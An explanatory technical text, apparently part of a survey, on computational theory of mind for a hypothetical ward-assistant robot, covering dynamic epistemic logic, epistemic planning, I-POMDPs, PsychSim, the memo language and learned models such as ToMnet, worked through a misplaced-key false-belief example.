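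An event model describes what happens next. It is structured like an epistemic model, but with events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition, which must hold for the event to occur, and a postcondition, which specifies the facts it changes. The two events here are $m$, in which Ben moves the key, and $n$, in which nothing happens. The postcondition of $m$ is $\neg p$, and the preconditions don't matter in this example. The actual event is $m$. Ben and R see it, so their arrows lead from $m$ to $m$. Ana thinks nothing happened, so her arrow leads from $m$ to $n$. From $n$, everyone's arrow leads back to $n$.

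The product update, written $\otimes$, combines the two models:

- The new worlds are the pairs $(w,e)$ in which $w$ satisfies the precondition of $e$.
- There is an arrow $(w,e)\to_i(v,f)$ exactly when $w\to_i v$ and $e\to_i f$.
- In $(w,e)$ the facts are those of $w$, except where the postcondition of $e$ changes them.

With one world and two events, R gets two worlds:

| World | Key | Ana's arrow leads to | Ben's and R's arrows lead to |
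|---|---|---|---|
| $(w,m)$, the actual world | drawer 2 | $(w,n)$ | $(w,m)$ |
| $(w,n)$ | drawer 1 | $(w,n)$ | $(w,n)$ |

The agents' beliefs follow from the arrows, with no rule written for any of them. R's arrow from the actual world $(w,m)$ stays there, so R believes the key is not in drawer 1 ($B_R\,\neg p$). Ana's arrow leads to $(w,n)$, so she wrongly believes the key is in drawer 1 ($B_{Ana}\,p$). Ben's arrow stays in $(w,m)$ and Ana's then leads to $(w,n)$, so Ben knows that Ana has the wrong drawer in mind ($B_{Ben}B_{Ana}\,p$). If we follow Ana's arrow first, it leads to $(w,n)$ and Ben's stays there, so Ana believes that Ben thinks the key is in drawer 1.

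### Who is watching

The flaw in this event model is that Ana's ignorance is part of it. Bolander points out that if Sally never leaves the room, the same kind of model still gives her a false belief. Recording who sees whom as facts in the worlds, and letting the arrows between events depend on those facts, solves this. Ana's arrow from $m$ then leads to $m$ if she sees Ben and to $n$ if she does not. The programmer can use the revised event model for any physical action by anyone.

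It also deals with the glass door. Before the move, R's model needs two worlds, both with the key in drawer 1. Ana is watching Ben in the actual world but not in the other. Ben's arrow leads from the actual world to the other one, because he thinks she has gone. The update for the move leaves three relevant worlds. In the actual world the key is in drawer 2, and Ana's arrow points back to that same world. Ben's arrow leads to a second world, where the key is also in drawer 2 but Ana's arrow leads to a third world, where the key is in drawer 1. So Ana knows where the key is, but Ben believes she doesn't.

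Bolander proves that no ordinary event model with two events can produce this result when everyone starts out agreeing about the key. The smallest model that works has three events, and its arrows already encode the answer, so whoever writes it must first work out the answer by hand. In general, an action that needs two events with conditional arrows would need $2^{n-1}+1$ events without them, where $n$ is the number of agents, or 513 events for a ward with ten staff.

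### From cameras and sentences to events

The logic needs something to supply it with a list of events. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, used two cameras and a humanoid robot called Pepper. People stood behind a table, moved coloured cubes between lidded boxes, and walked in and out. When a hand reached a cube and the cube then disappeared into a box, the software recorded an action and updated the model.

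Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot acted out the Sally-Anne story in 25 runs, and the robot identified the false belief correctly every time. In most runs, though, it missed at least one action, usually because someone moved a cube too fast for the cameras, and the experimenters asked the person to repeat it. The perfect score therefore confirms, as expected, that the logic works on correct input, but it gives little idea of how the robot would do if people did not repeat the actions it missed. In a harder story, used to test the method's generality, two people each saw a cube end up in box 2, and each wrongly believed that the other thought it was in box 1. The robot answered correctly without any new programming.

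It also does a simple version of R's job. When a person says they have come for a cube, the robot checks whether they have the wrong box in mind and speaks only if they do. It makes a similar check when someone reaches for a box.

If events are described in text, a language model can read them. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses DEL to train a checker for the reasoning of small language models. The researchers generated 20,000 stories in which people move objects, leave rooms and make claims, with questions such as where Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe thinks the celery is. A DEL simulator computed the correct answer after each sentence. GPT-4o-mini reasoned through the same stories step by step, and the researchers used the simulator's answers to label which steps were wrong. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on these labels to score single steps. At test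 time, a small model writes up to 1,024 separate chains of reasoning, the checker scores them, and the system selects the answer with the highest total score.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a single attempt and with the checker:

| Model | All questions, alone | All questions, with checker | Fourth-order, alone | Fourth-order, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.4 | 81.0 | 36.8 | 75.0 |
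| Qwen3-4B | 75.1 | 84.5 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.3 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 47.5 |

Choosing the most common answer among the samples did not help, so the gains come from the checker and not just from the extra sampling. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the checker is larger than the models in the table, the test stories come from the same generator as the checker's training stories, and Wu and colleagues report the best of four ways of combining the step scores. On stories written by hand, Qwen3-4B improved from 84.4% to 89.4%, but the smallest model fell from 14.5% to 12.5% on false-belief questions. In a variant that applies the checker after every step, Qwen3-8B rose from 60.4% to 87.0% overall but fell from 96.5% to 80.0% on questions about where the object really is, the easiest kind.

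The simulator's labels are also correct only under the rules of the stories. One rule is that listeners believe a speaker who left the room later than they did. Ana might well believe Ben for that reason, but the logic cannot establish that she will. Fixed rules are an advantage for creating test material. *MindGames* (2023) uses DEL to generate new problems for language models, because the models may have seen the published tests in training.

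### Planning to change what someone believes

R can also run the update on actions it has not yet taken. In epistemic planning, an agent looks for actions that bring about a desired state of knowledge or belief. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, defines a problem by a starting model $s_0$, a set of actions and a goal formula $\varphi$. A solution is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, such that

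$$s_0\otimes a_1\otimes\cdots\otimes a_n\models\varphi.$$

In Bolander's example, a father wants his daughter's birthday present wrapped and at home without her knowing he has it. If people see whatever happens in the room they are in, and she is at home, the planner computes that he must wrap it at the post office.

R's goal might be that Ana's belief about the key is true, written $(p\wedge B_{Ana}\,p)\vee(\neg p\wedge B_{Ana}\,\neg p)$. R can achieve this by telling her where the key is. If R has an arm, it can also put the key back in drawer 1 before she gets there, which makes her belief true without interrupting her. If Ben has left by then, he will now have a false belief about which drawer the key is in. A planner can find such a solution because it searches over facts and beliefs together.

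Ordinary planning programs work with lists of true-or-false facts, and decades of engineering have made them fast. In 2015 two groups translated restricted epistemic problems into that form. *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, by Muise, Belle and colleagues, turns each nested belief, such as "Ben believes that Ana believes $p$", into one such fact. The planner has no information about how these facts are related, so the translation adds side effects to every action. If one agent tells another a secret, the action makes "she believes it" true and "she believes the opposite" false. The method plans from one agent's viewpoint, limits the depth of nesting, and excludes either-or beliefs, so R could not record that Ana thinks the key is in drawer 1 or drawer 3 but doesn't know which.

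*Beliefs in Multiagent Planning* (Kominis and Geffner, 2015) allows that kind of uncertainty. In one of its problems, three agents are in a row of four rooms, and speech carries only to the next room. The agent in room 1 has to find out a fact in room 2 and pass it to the agent in room 3 without the agent in room 2 hearing. The shortest plan is to learn the fact, walk on to room 4 and speak there. But Kominis and Geffner assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that every event is public, even if what a sensor reveals is private. Under these assumptions agents can be ignorant but never mistaken, so the planner could not represent Ana's problem.

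Later planners relax some of these limits. *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018) allows either-or beliefs and plans that branch on what an agent observes. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) uses product updates to plan a robot's actions around the false beliefs a human partner may form while out of the room. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, still uses translation, compiling goals about nested knowledge into ordinary planning problems. In one problem, an agent puts a bowl on a table and then needs two messages, one to tell its partner where the bowl is and another to confirm that the partner knows.

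### How big the models get, and whether planning ever ends

Each two-event action can double the number of worlds. Dissing and Bolander's harder story has ten actions, enough to turn one world into 1,024. The robot ended up with four because it discards every world that no chain of arrows reaches from the actual one. Another standard technique, bisimulation contraction, merges worlds that satisfy the same formulas, and Bolander calls it indispensable in practice. Neither technique helps much when an agent really is uncertain about many facts. If R does not know which of twenty drawers are locked, the initial model needs about a million worlds. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) describes two planners that work directly on epistemic models and handle unlimited nesting, as long as the initial state does not have too many worlds.

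A more basic limit is that planning in its general form is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. Bolander reports that this is true even with two agents and actions that change no physical facts. R can still keep track of events, which only requires computing one update after another, and a search limited to plans of, say, ten steps always finishes.

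Researchers have also found restrictions that make the general question decidable. One is to let preconditions mention only physical facts, although the known upper bound on running time then rises very steeply with the depth of the goal. If the actions also don't change any physical facts, the problem is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning. The restriction on preconditions is significant for an assistant that talks to people, because it excludes rules such as "R says this only if R believes it".

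### Perfect reasoners who cannot change their minds

These models define belief so that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that keys go into drawer 2 after the evening round and that the round is over. In the model, she therefore believes that the key is in drawer 2, so R says nothing. In practice, a worried nurse may never make that inference. Because of such idealisations, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model how real agents reason about each other, and proposes a framework closer to the findings of cognitive science. A belief base that stores only explicit statements avoids the problem, but someone must then decide which inferences Ana does make.

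For the ward, the most serious problem with these models arises when R speaks. Telling Ana that the key is in drawer 2 is an event with the precondition $\neg p$, so the update deletes every world where $p$ holds, including $(w,n)$, the only world she considered possible. She now has no arrows, and an agent without arrows believes everything, including that the key both is and is not in drawer 1. The same thing happens if she opens drawer 1 and finds it empty. Bolander avoids the problem by leaving out announcements, and Dissing and Bolander acknowledge that their models cannot represent someone recovering from a false belief. Their robot can correct a person, but it has no sound way to work out what the person believes afterwards. Muise and colleagues' switches handle this case better because the new belief overwrites its opposite.

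Bolander proposes solving this with the plausibility model, developed by Baltag and Smets. Each agent ranks the worlds it considers possible and believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones, but it keeps the others in the ranking. When Ben moves the key, Ana ranks "nothing happened" above "Ben moved it", so she still believes $p$. When R tells her that $p$ is false, the update deletes the top world and the next one becomes the most plausible. She then believes that the key is in drawer 2 and that Ben moved it while she was away.

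Someone has to supply the rankings, and they give only an order. R can rank "nobody has told Ana" above "somebody has told her", but the ranking is the same whether the odds are 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. R needs the odds to decide whether an interruption is worth the disturbance.

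## Assigning probabilities to how other agents think and decide

R should warn Ana if the disturbance would be less bad than the search it is likely to save her. To compare the two, R needs a probability that she is about to open the wrong drawer and a number for how bad each outcome would be.

### The key example in numbers

Let R give a probability of 0.3 to Ana having seen the move, perhaps through the glass door. If she did not see it, R expects her to go to drawer 1 with probability 0.9. If she did see it, the probability is 0.1, since she might forget or go there out of habit. The overall probability that she goes to drawer 1 is

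$$0.7\times 0.9+0.3\times 0.1=0.66.$$

Ana loses 10 if she wastes a search, R loses 2 by interrupting her, and a warning always works. If R counts both losses fully, silence has an expected loss of $0.66\times 10=6.6$ and speaking has a loss of 2, so R should speak. Silence is better only when R is more than 87.5% sure that Ana saw the move. The expected loss from silence is 4.9 at 51% and 1.1 at 99%.

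Now suppose R has not spoken yet and sees Ana walk to drawer 1. Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(\text{did not see}\mid\text{drawer 1})=\frac{0.7\times 0.9}{0.66}\approx 0.95.$$

If she walks to drawer 2 instead, the probability that she saw the move rises from 0.3 to $0.27/0.34$, or about 0.79. TomAbd's standard filter could reject the explanation that she saw the move, and R would then continue to treat her as misinformed. With probabilities, R revises the belief it attributes to her by the same rule it uses for everything else, as long as it gave the right explanation some probability beforehand.

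R could also wait to see which way she goes. If a warning at that point still saved her the whole search, R would interrupt only 66% of the time, and the expected cost would fall from 2 to 1.32. But by then she would already have walked part of the way for nothing. If the cost of that wasted walk is more than about 1, R does better to speak immediately. A POMDP planner makes this comparison automatically, because it values each action partly by what the agent will know afterwards.

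### Working backwards from actions to beliefs and goals

The calculation for drawer 1 is a small case of Bayesian inverse planning. Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, describe the method in two steps. The observer assumes that people choose more or less rationally, given what they believe and want, which yields a forward model from mental states to actions. Bayes' rule then inverts the model:

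$$\Pr(\text{belief, goal}\mid\text{actions})\propto\Pr(\text{actions}\mid\text{belief, goal})\,\Pr(\text{belief, goal}).$$

R's answer changes if it also considers Ana's goals. Suppose drawer 1 contains pens, and R gives a probability of 0.2 to Ana having come for one. Someone who wants a pen goes to drawer 1 with probability 0.9. When Ana walks there, the probability that she is mistaken about the key is about 0.71 instead of 0.95, and the probability that she wants a pen is about 0.25. Abduction would also have found both explanations, but it would not have assigned them probabilities.

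In a well-known study by Baker and colleagues, a program takes as input a cartoon of a hungry graduate student's path around campus in search of a food truck. It infers which food the student prefers and where the student initially believed each truck was, even when those beliefs were false. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's answers predict human judgements of the same scenes very well. This is good evidence that people reason about such scenes in a similar way, but weaker evidence that the inferences are right, because the comparison is with what other people think the student believes.

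Representing beliefs about many objects can require a large calculation. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) splits a person's belief into a separate probability distribution for each object's location. For five objects that could each be in any of four drawers, this requires 20 probabilities instead of 1,024.

If R models Ana as someone who wants the key and looks where she believes it is, it can predict where she will look even the first time someone puts the key in a third drawer. R could instead count how often Ana goes to each drawer. Counting takes little computation and needs no assumptions about how she thinks, but the counts are useless when the key is first put in a new drawer.

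### The interactive POMDP

Unless the designer adds other agents' beliefs to the state by hand, an ordinary POMDP treats their actions as noise in the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses a standard toy problem to show why this is a problem. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct door 85% of the time. With one move left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure the prize is behind it.

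In the two-agent version, the tiger is placed behind a random door again whenever either agent opens one, and each agent can hear, fairly reliably, which door the other opens. An agent that treats the other agent as noise has to discount every growl it heard earlier, since the tiger may have moved. It also cannot learn anything about the other agent, because the noise has a fixed distribution. An agent that models the other can predict when it is likely to open a door. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that, if the other agent behaves as modelled, the resulting plans are at least as good as those of a comparable POMDP, and usually better.

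Their interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, keeps the parts of a POMDP but changes what counts as a state. For an agent $i$ that interacts with one other agent $j$, an interactive state is a pair

$$(s,m)\in S\times M_j,$$

where $S$ contains the physical states and $M_j$ the possible models of $j$. Some of these models are "intentional". They give $j$ a belief, a set of actions, a way of sensing the world and a reward function, and assume that $j$ chooses the best action in light of these. Others are "subintentional" and predict actions without mentioning beliefs or goals. The simplest gives every action the same probability.

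This approach assumes that no agent can directly observe another's model or directly change it by acting. R therefore has to infer what Ana believes from what she does. If R wants Ana to believe that the key is in drawer 2, it can only say so, which she may or may not hear, and then estimate what she now believes. This is more cautious than the rule in Panisson and colleagues' agents, which record that the receiver believes a message as soon as they have sent it.

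Ana's model may include a model of R, which includes a model of Ana, and so on. If the nesting is unlimited, a program can get closer and closer to the answer but never finish the calculation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models from the bottom up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. R therefore has first-order theory of mind at level 1 and second-order theory of mind at level 2. An agent at any level may fail to predict another that reasons more deeply.

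### The belief update, term by term

After R acts and observes something, it updates its probability for each pair of a physical state and a model. In slightly simplified notation, with $a$ for the two agents' actions taken together, the rule is

$$b'(s',m')=\eta\sum_{s,m}b(s,m)\sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid m)\,T(s,a,s')\,O_i(s',a,o_i)\sum_{o_j}O_j(s',a,o_j)\,\tau(m,a_j,o_j,m').$$

- $b(s,m)$ is R's earlier probability for that state of the ward together with that model of Ana.
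- $\Pr(a_j\mid m)$ is the probability that Ana does $a_j$ if $m$ describes her correctly. R sums over her possible actions because it may not see what she does.
- $T(s,a,s')$ and $O_i(s',a,o_i)$ are R's transition and observation probabilities, as in an ordinary POMDP, except that both now depend on Ana's action as well as R's.
- $O_j(s',a,o_j)$ is the probability that Ana observes $o_j$, and $\tau$ is 1 if this observation would change her model from $m$ to $m'$ and 0 otherwise.
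- $\eta$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Only Ana's belief changes from $m$ to $m'$. Her goals and abilities stay fixed.

In this example, the physical state includes whether Ana is watching, which R gives a probability of 0.3, and Ben's move is part of $T$. Before the move, R is sure that the key is in drawer 1 and that Ana believes so. When R sees Ben move the key, $T$ and $O_i$ shift all the probability to states with the key in drawer 2. In the states where Ana is watching, $O_j$ makes it likely that she sees the move, and $\tau$ updates her belief to match. In the other states, she doesn't see the move, so her belief doesn't change. R now assigns a probability of 0.7 to Ana still believing the key is in drawer 1. When she heads for drawer 1, the factor $\Pr(a_j\mid m)$ raises this to 0.95.

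Bayes' rule can also handle the case where the simpler logical models fail, when Ana opens drawer 1 and finds it empty. If her model gave even a small probability to someone having moved the key, the rule now makes that probability large. If the designer set it to zero, the update divides by zero and this model fails too.

### Weighted goals and doubtful messages in PsychSim

*PsychSim* (Marsella, Pynadath and Read, 2004) presents a tool for simulating people that uses similar ideas. Its running example is a school class with a bully, a victim, onlookers and a teacher. The state is a list of numbers, such as each person's power and how much each supports the others. An agent's goals are weights on these numbers and on certain actions. The bully wants more power for himself, less for the victim and the teacher, and laughter from the onlookers. A large weight on the victim's weakness produces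 a sadistic bully, and a large weight on laughter produces one who wants attention.

Each agent also has a complete model of every other agent, including that agent's beliefs, goals and way of choosing. To keep the set-up manageable, the user picks these models from stereotypes such as "selfish", "altruistic" and "dominance-seeking". The teacher may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the bully thinks she is weak.

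To choose an action, an agent computes the immediate effect of each option, predicts how the others will respond over the next few steps, and adds up how well each resulting state satisfies its goals. Each agent assumes that the others look ahead fewer steps than it does, although they all look ahead equally far. Marsella and colleagues chose this false assumption deliberately because it saves a great deal of computing and, in their view, matches how people think about each other. Thespian, a later system built on PsychSim, also derives characters' emotions from these lookahead calculations.

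PsychSim agents do not simply believe what others say. Suppose Ben tells R that Ana knows about the move. A PsychSim agent in R's place would weigh several things:

- It would replay the past twice, once on the assumption that the message is true and once on the assumption that it is false, and check which version makes people's actions look more sensible. If Ana has just said that she is off to drawer 1, Ben's message fits badly.
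- It would compare how well it expects to do in future if it accepts the message and if it rejects it.
- It would ask what Ben gains if R believes him. He may not want Ana to hear that he moved the key.
- It would take into account how far it trusts Ben and how far his past actions have helped its own goals.

The agent uses a weighted sum of these to decide whether to accept the message. The replay and the check on Ben's motives would be useful to R. Preferring a belief because it promises a better future is wishful thinking, which is appropriate for a simulated bully but not for a ward assistant. The trust rule is also risky, because an agent trusts a sender more whenever it accepts that sender's message, whether or not the message turns out to be true, so a plausible liar becomes more and more believable.

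The replay score adds up how much each observed action was worth to the agent that took it, but this total is not a probability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Posterior Probabilities of Mental Models* (Ito, Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) compares several ways to derive probabilities for candidate models and the conditions under which each works.

### Inference inside inference

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that also makes random choices. One run of R's program might randomly choose whether Ana saw the move and then where she goes. In 100 runs, she goes to drawer 1 about 66 times, and in 63 of these she did not see the move. To condition on an observation, the system keeps the runs that match it or gives them more weight. If R observes Ana at drawer 1, the probability that she did not see the move is 63 out of 66, which is again about 0.95. The designer writes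 only how causes lead to actions, and a general algorithm infers the causes from the observed actions.

Such a program can contain another program. If Ana chooses partly by guessing what R will do, then R's program runs an inference about Ana, and each run includes Ana's own inference about R. A Bayesian network, the usual diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, cannot express this because it has a fixed set of variables and no way to put one inference inside another.

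Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, simulated a chase on a map of Bremen. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view tries to spot a runner whose start, goal and route it does not know. At each step, the chaser samples routes for itself and, for each one, samples routes the runner might take. It gives more weight to those of its own routes that would keep the runner in view longer. The imagined runner also samples routes for a naive chaser that heads for a random goal, and prefers to stay out of that chaser's sight.

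They compared this chaser with a simpler one that expects the runner to take an ordinary route, running each pairing of chaser and runner 50 times. Both caught a naive runner 49 times, so expecting a clever runner did no harm there. Against a runner that avoids being seen, the simpler chaser succeeded 18 times and the deeper one 28 times. That gap could conceivably be due to chance. The deeper chaser also had an unusual advantage, because the evasive runner was a copy of the runner in its own program.

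Nesting takes many samples. With a total of 2,048 imagined runner routes at each step, the designer has to decide how many routes of its own the chaser considers and how many runner routes it tests each one against. When Seaman and colleagues had the chaser consider fewer routes and test each against more runner routes, the estimates became steadier, but they became unreliable again when the chaser considered very few. This experiment alone called the route planner more than four million times.

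### A theory of mind as a programming language

Every program described so far models one situation. Baker and colleagues' program, for example, mixes general reasoning about beliefs and desires with routines for walking distances and brick walls. Chandra and colleagues argue that none of these programs is a theory of mind, just as no single circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. They propose that a theory of mind is more like a programming language that can express all such models and, as far as possible, only such models.

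Their example is memo, a language whose basic statements include `knows`, `wants`, `thinks`, `chooses` and `observes`. In memo, the key example looks roughly like this:

```
r: thinks[
  ana: given(saw in Saw, wpp=prior(saw)),
  ana: chooses(d in Drawer, wpp=goes_to(saw, d))
]
r: observes_that [ana.d == {Drawer.ONE}]
return r[Pr[ana.saw == {Saw.NO}]]
```

`wpp` means "with probability proportional to". The functions `prior` and `goes_to` contain the numbers from the example and are written in ordinary Python, because details about the drawers aren't part of a theory of mind. The result is 0.95.

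The practical benefit of memo is that its compiler catches some modeling mistakes. In one of Chandra and colleagues' examples, Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but does not know which one he will choose. If a programmer forgets to average over her uncertainty, the program in effect sends Zoe to whichever bar Ali is in, and the memo compiler reports an error. The corresponding program in WebPPL, a general probabilistic language, runs and returns a probability of almost 100% that they meet, because WebPPL has no way to mark that Zoe controls her own choice but not his. On the ward, the same mistake would give R a plan to speak exactly when Ana is wrong, as if it could read her mind.

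Removing `thinks` and `observes` from memo leaves a smaller language in which an agent can know things or not know them but can never be wrong. If a candy box actually contains a pencil, a model written in this language predicts that a friend will expect to find a pencil, and three-year-olds make the same prediction. Chandra and colleagues designed the smaller language to produce this result, so the match does not test their proposal. Still, removing the two constructs specifies precisely what a child or program lacks if it cannot represent false beliefs.

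Memo can also express an I-POMDP. Chandra and colleagues argue against using I-POMDPs for everything, because the most general model also takes the most computation, and many situations need only part of it. In memo, the programmer adds a level of nesting only where the situation needs it. Chandra and colleagues also show that a language model can write the memo program from a description in plain English.

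### Several people at once

Suppose R has to follow Ana, Ben and a third colleague, and considers four candidate models of each, such as one for each combination of whether the person knows about the key and whether they want it. To represent its uncertainty completely, R needs a probability for each joint hypothesis, which picks one model for every colleague. There are $4\times 4\times 4=64$ joint hypotheses for three colleagues and more than a million for ten. In an I-POMDP, each joint hypothesis also has to be combined with every possible state of the ward.

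R can track each person separately, which needs only $4+4+4=12$ probabilities, or 40 for ten colleagues, but then R can't represent how their beliefs are related. Suppose R thinks there is a one-half chance that someone announced the move at a meeting all three attended, so either all three know or none of them does. With separate records, R assigns a probability of 0.25 to Ben knowing while Ana does not, which is impossible. When Ben then mentions drawer 2, R should conclude that Ana knows too, but her record stays at one half and R interrupts her unnecessarily.

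With nested models, an agent that considers at most $M$ models at each level and reasons to level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show. Solving even one POMDP exactly for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

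For large groups, Gurney and colleagues mention using one model for the "average member", which takes little computation but cannot single out the person who missed the meeting. A proposal in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is to represent everyone's beliefs together as one point in a space with few dimensions and track the point as it moves. This could keep connections between people, but it covers only first-order beliefs, so R could not use it to represent what Ben thinks Ana believes.

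### Cheaper methods and what they give up

*Merging models.* Many candidate models lead to the same behaviour, so R needs only one model for each behaviour. Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, tested this on the school class. The bully does not know how much the teacher cares about each of three students. Dividing her concern among them in steps of 0.1 gives 66 possible teachers. For each of 66 types of bully, they kept one teacher for each distinct way of behaving towards him, which left four or five. The teacher had 2,401 possible policies for responding to what the students do, but chose only eight of them across all 4,356 pairings of teacher and bully.

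The method saves computation only late in the process, because the program has to work out how each teacher would behave before it can discard any. It also merges a worried Ana with a hurried Ana because both walk to the same drawer, although R may have good reason to treat them differently. Pynadath and Marsella's second method avoids this by merging two models only if confusing them would not leave the modelling agent worse off by its own standards. A third version allows a loss up to a fixed limit so that it can keep fewer models.

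*Sampling.* R can replace its full distribution with a limited number of samples, each containing a state of the ward and a model of Ana. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2009) does this at every level, so the beliefs inside each model also consist of samples. It also samples possible future observations, so the planner does not have to plan for every one. Unlikely possibilities can disappear from the sample. With ten samples, an explanation with a probability of 0.05 is missing about 60% of the time, and if it is the true one, R cannot recover it by reweighting the rest.

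*Simpler planning.* *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists several fast methods for ordinary POMDPs that may also help here. One of them, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will be gone after the current step. If R used QMDP, it would never use a step to ask Ana what she is looking for, because it would expect to find out anyway.

*Keeping only the most likely model* takes the least computation, and in the original example it gives the right answer. The most likely model is that Ana did not see the move, so R predicts drawer 1 and speaks. If the probability that she saw it is 0.6 instead, R assumes that she did, expects a loss of 1 from silence, and says nothing, although the full calculation gives an expected loss of 4.2. This method leads R to the wrong decision whenever the probability that she saw the move is between 0.5 and 0.875.

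*Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) proposes I-POMDP Lite, a method for competitive settings that assumes the other agent sees everything. R would still be uncertain about the state of the world, but would predict Ana's behaviour as if she knew the state exactly and thought that R did too. Her predicted behaviour then depends only on the physical state, so R can compute it in advance and does not need a distribution over her beliefs. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of steps planned and the depth of reasoning.

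Hoang and Low had both kinds of planner play a game with ten states in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The full I-POMDP was itself an approximate version, the best available at the time. The scores are average total rewards over 1,000 contests:

| Planner | Steps ahead | Against an opponent with a partial view | Against an opponent that sees everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
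| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | – |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 seconds |

I-POMDP Lite assumes that its opponent sees everything, so its large win against such an opponent is expected. The result against the opponent with a partial view is more informative, because that opponent fits the assumptions of the full I-POMDP. I-POMDP Lite, the simpler planner, still scored higher, mainly because it could plan further ahead.

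Hoang and Low also prove that the loss from a wrong prediction grows at most in proportion to the error in the predicted action probabilities. That error may be small where everyone can see what matters, as with cars at a crossing, but on the ward it is about as large as it can be. I-POMDP Lite is fast because it assumes that the other agent sees everything. An agent that sees everything cannot have a false belief, so the method leaves out Ana's false belief, which R needs to know about. It predicts that Ana will go to drawer 2, and R says nothing.

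*Learning a summary.* *NestRL* (2026), which deals with teams of people and programs, replaces explicit tracking of nested beliefs with a learned component that condenses the interaction history into a few numbers. The agent chooses its actions from these numbers and its current observation. This is fast once training is over, but an engineer can no longer look up the program's estimate of what Ana believes.

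### People who do not choose the best action

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition, an intentional model gives a probability of zero to any action that is not optimal. If Ana believes that the key is in drawer 1, wants it, and stops on the way to look out of the window, R has to reject the correct model of her. The usual remedy is to make better actions more likely without making them certain:

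$$\Pr(a)\propto e^{\lambda U(a)},$$

where $U(a)$ is the value of the action to the person and $\lambda$ measures how reliably they choose well. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they come close to always picking the best action. With two drawers, R's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in $\lambda U$. Memo programs typically use this rule. PsychSim usually uses it for models of other agents as well, partly to allow for details that those models leave out.

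The formula treats mistakes as random slips, but many mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose Ana finds drawer 1 empty, then opens it a second and a third time because she is too upset to think. If each visit is a slip with a probability of 0.1, three in a row have a probability of 0.001. R will look for a better explanation among its models, and may decide that she wants something else from the drawer. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge this tendency in PsychSim, whose agents interpret everything that others do as the pursuit of some goal, even if the behaviour comes from an arbitrary random process.

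The I-POMDP can give a better answer because its models need not be rational. R can include a subintentional model in which Ana goes to drawer 1 out of habit nine times in ten, whatever she has found there. If R initially gives that model a probability of 5%, and the only alternative is that each visit was a slip, three visits raise the probability to about 97%. PsychSim also lets the designer replace an agent's reasoning with fixed rules. Gurney and colleagues point out that such rules are enough to model much everyday behaviour, such as buying sweets in a corner shop, where the customer follows a familiar script without thinking about what the shopkeeper wants.

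Each extra model adds more hypotheses and more ways to explain the same action. Ana could return to drawer 1 out of habit, because she believes someone has put the key back, or to look for a pen. R may have to ask her to find out which. The designer also has to set the starting probabilities, including the 5% for habit, and would probably guess them less accurately than a program that had watched the staff for a month.

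## Learned models of other agents and language models

A program that had watched the ward for a month could estimate how often Ana goes back to a drawer out of habit. Its recordings would also include details no designer would think to write down, such as the cupboard she always checks before a night shift. Text contains even more, because novels, diaries and nursing handbooks describe what worried people do and what they take for granted. A model trained on enough of it can often handle a situation for which nobody has written a rule. The drawback of learning is that an engineer can't simply look up which beliefs a trained network attributes to Ana, and several of the systems below try to restore that ability.

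### Predicting the next action from past behaviour

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained ToMnet, a neural network with three parts, to predict what other agents would do next. On the ward, a "character net" would compress recordings of Ana's earlier shifts into a vector, a short list of numbers. A "mental net" would do the same for what she has done so far today. A "prediction net" would then take both vectors and the current scene, and output a probability for each of her possible next actions.

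*ToMCAT* (2025) uses the same design for agents that work in teams, and computes the character vector as an average over past episodes:

$$e_{\text{char}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} f_\theta(\psi,\tau_p).$$

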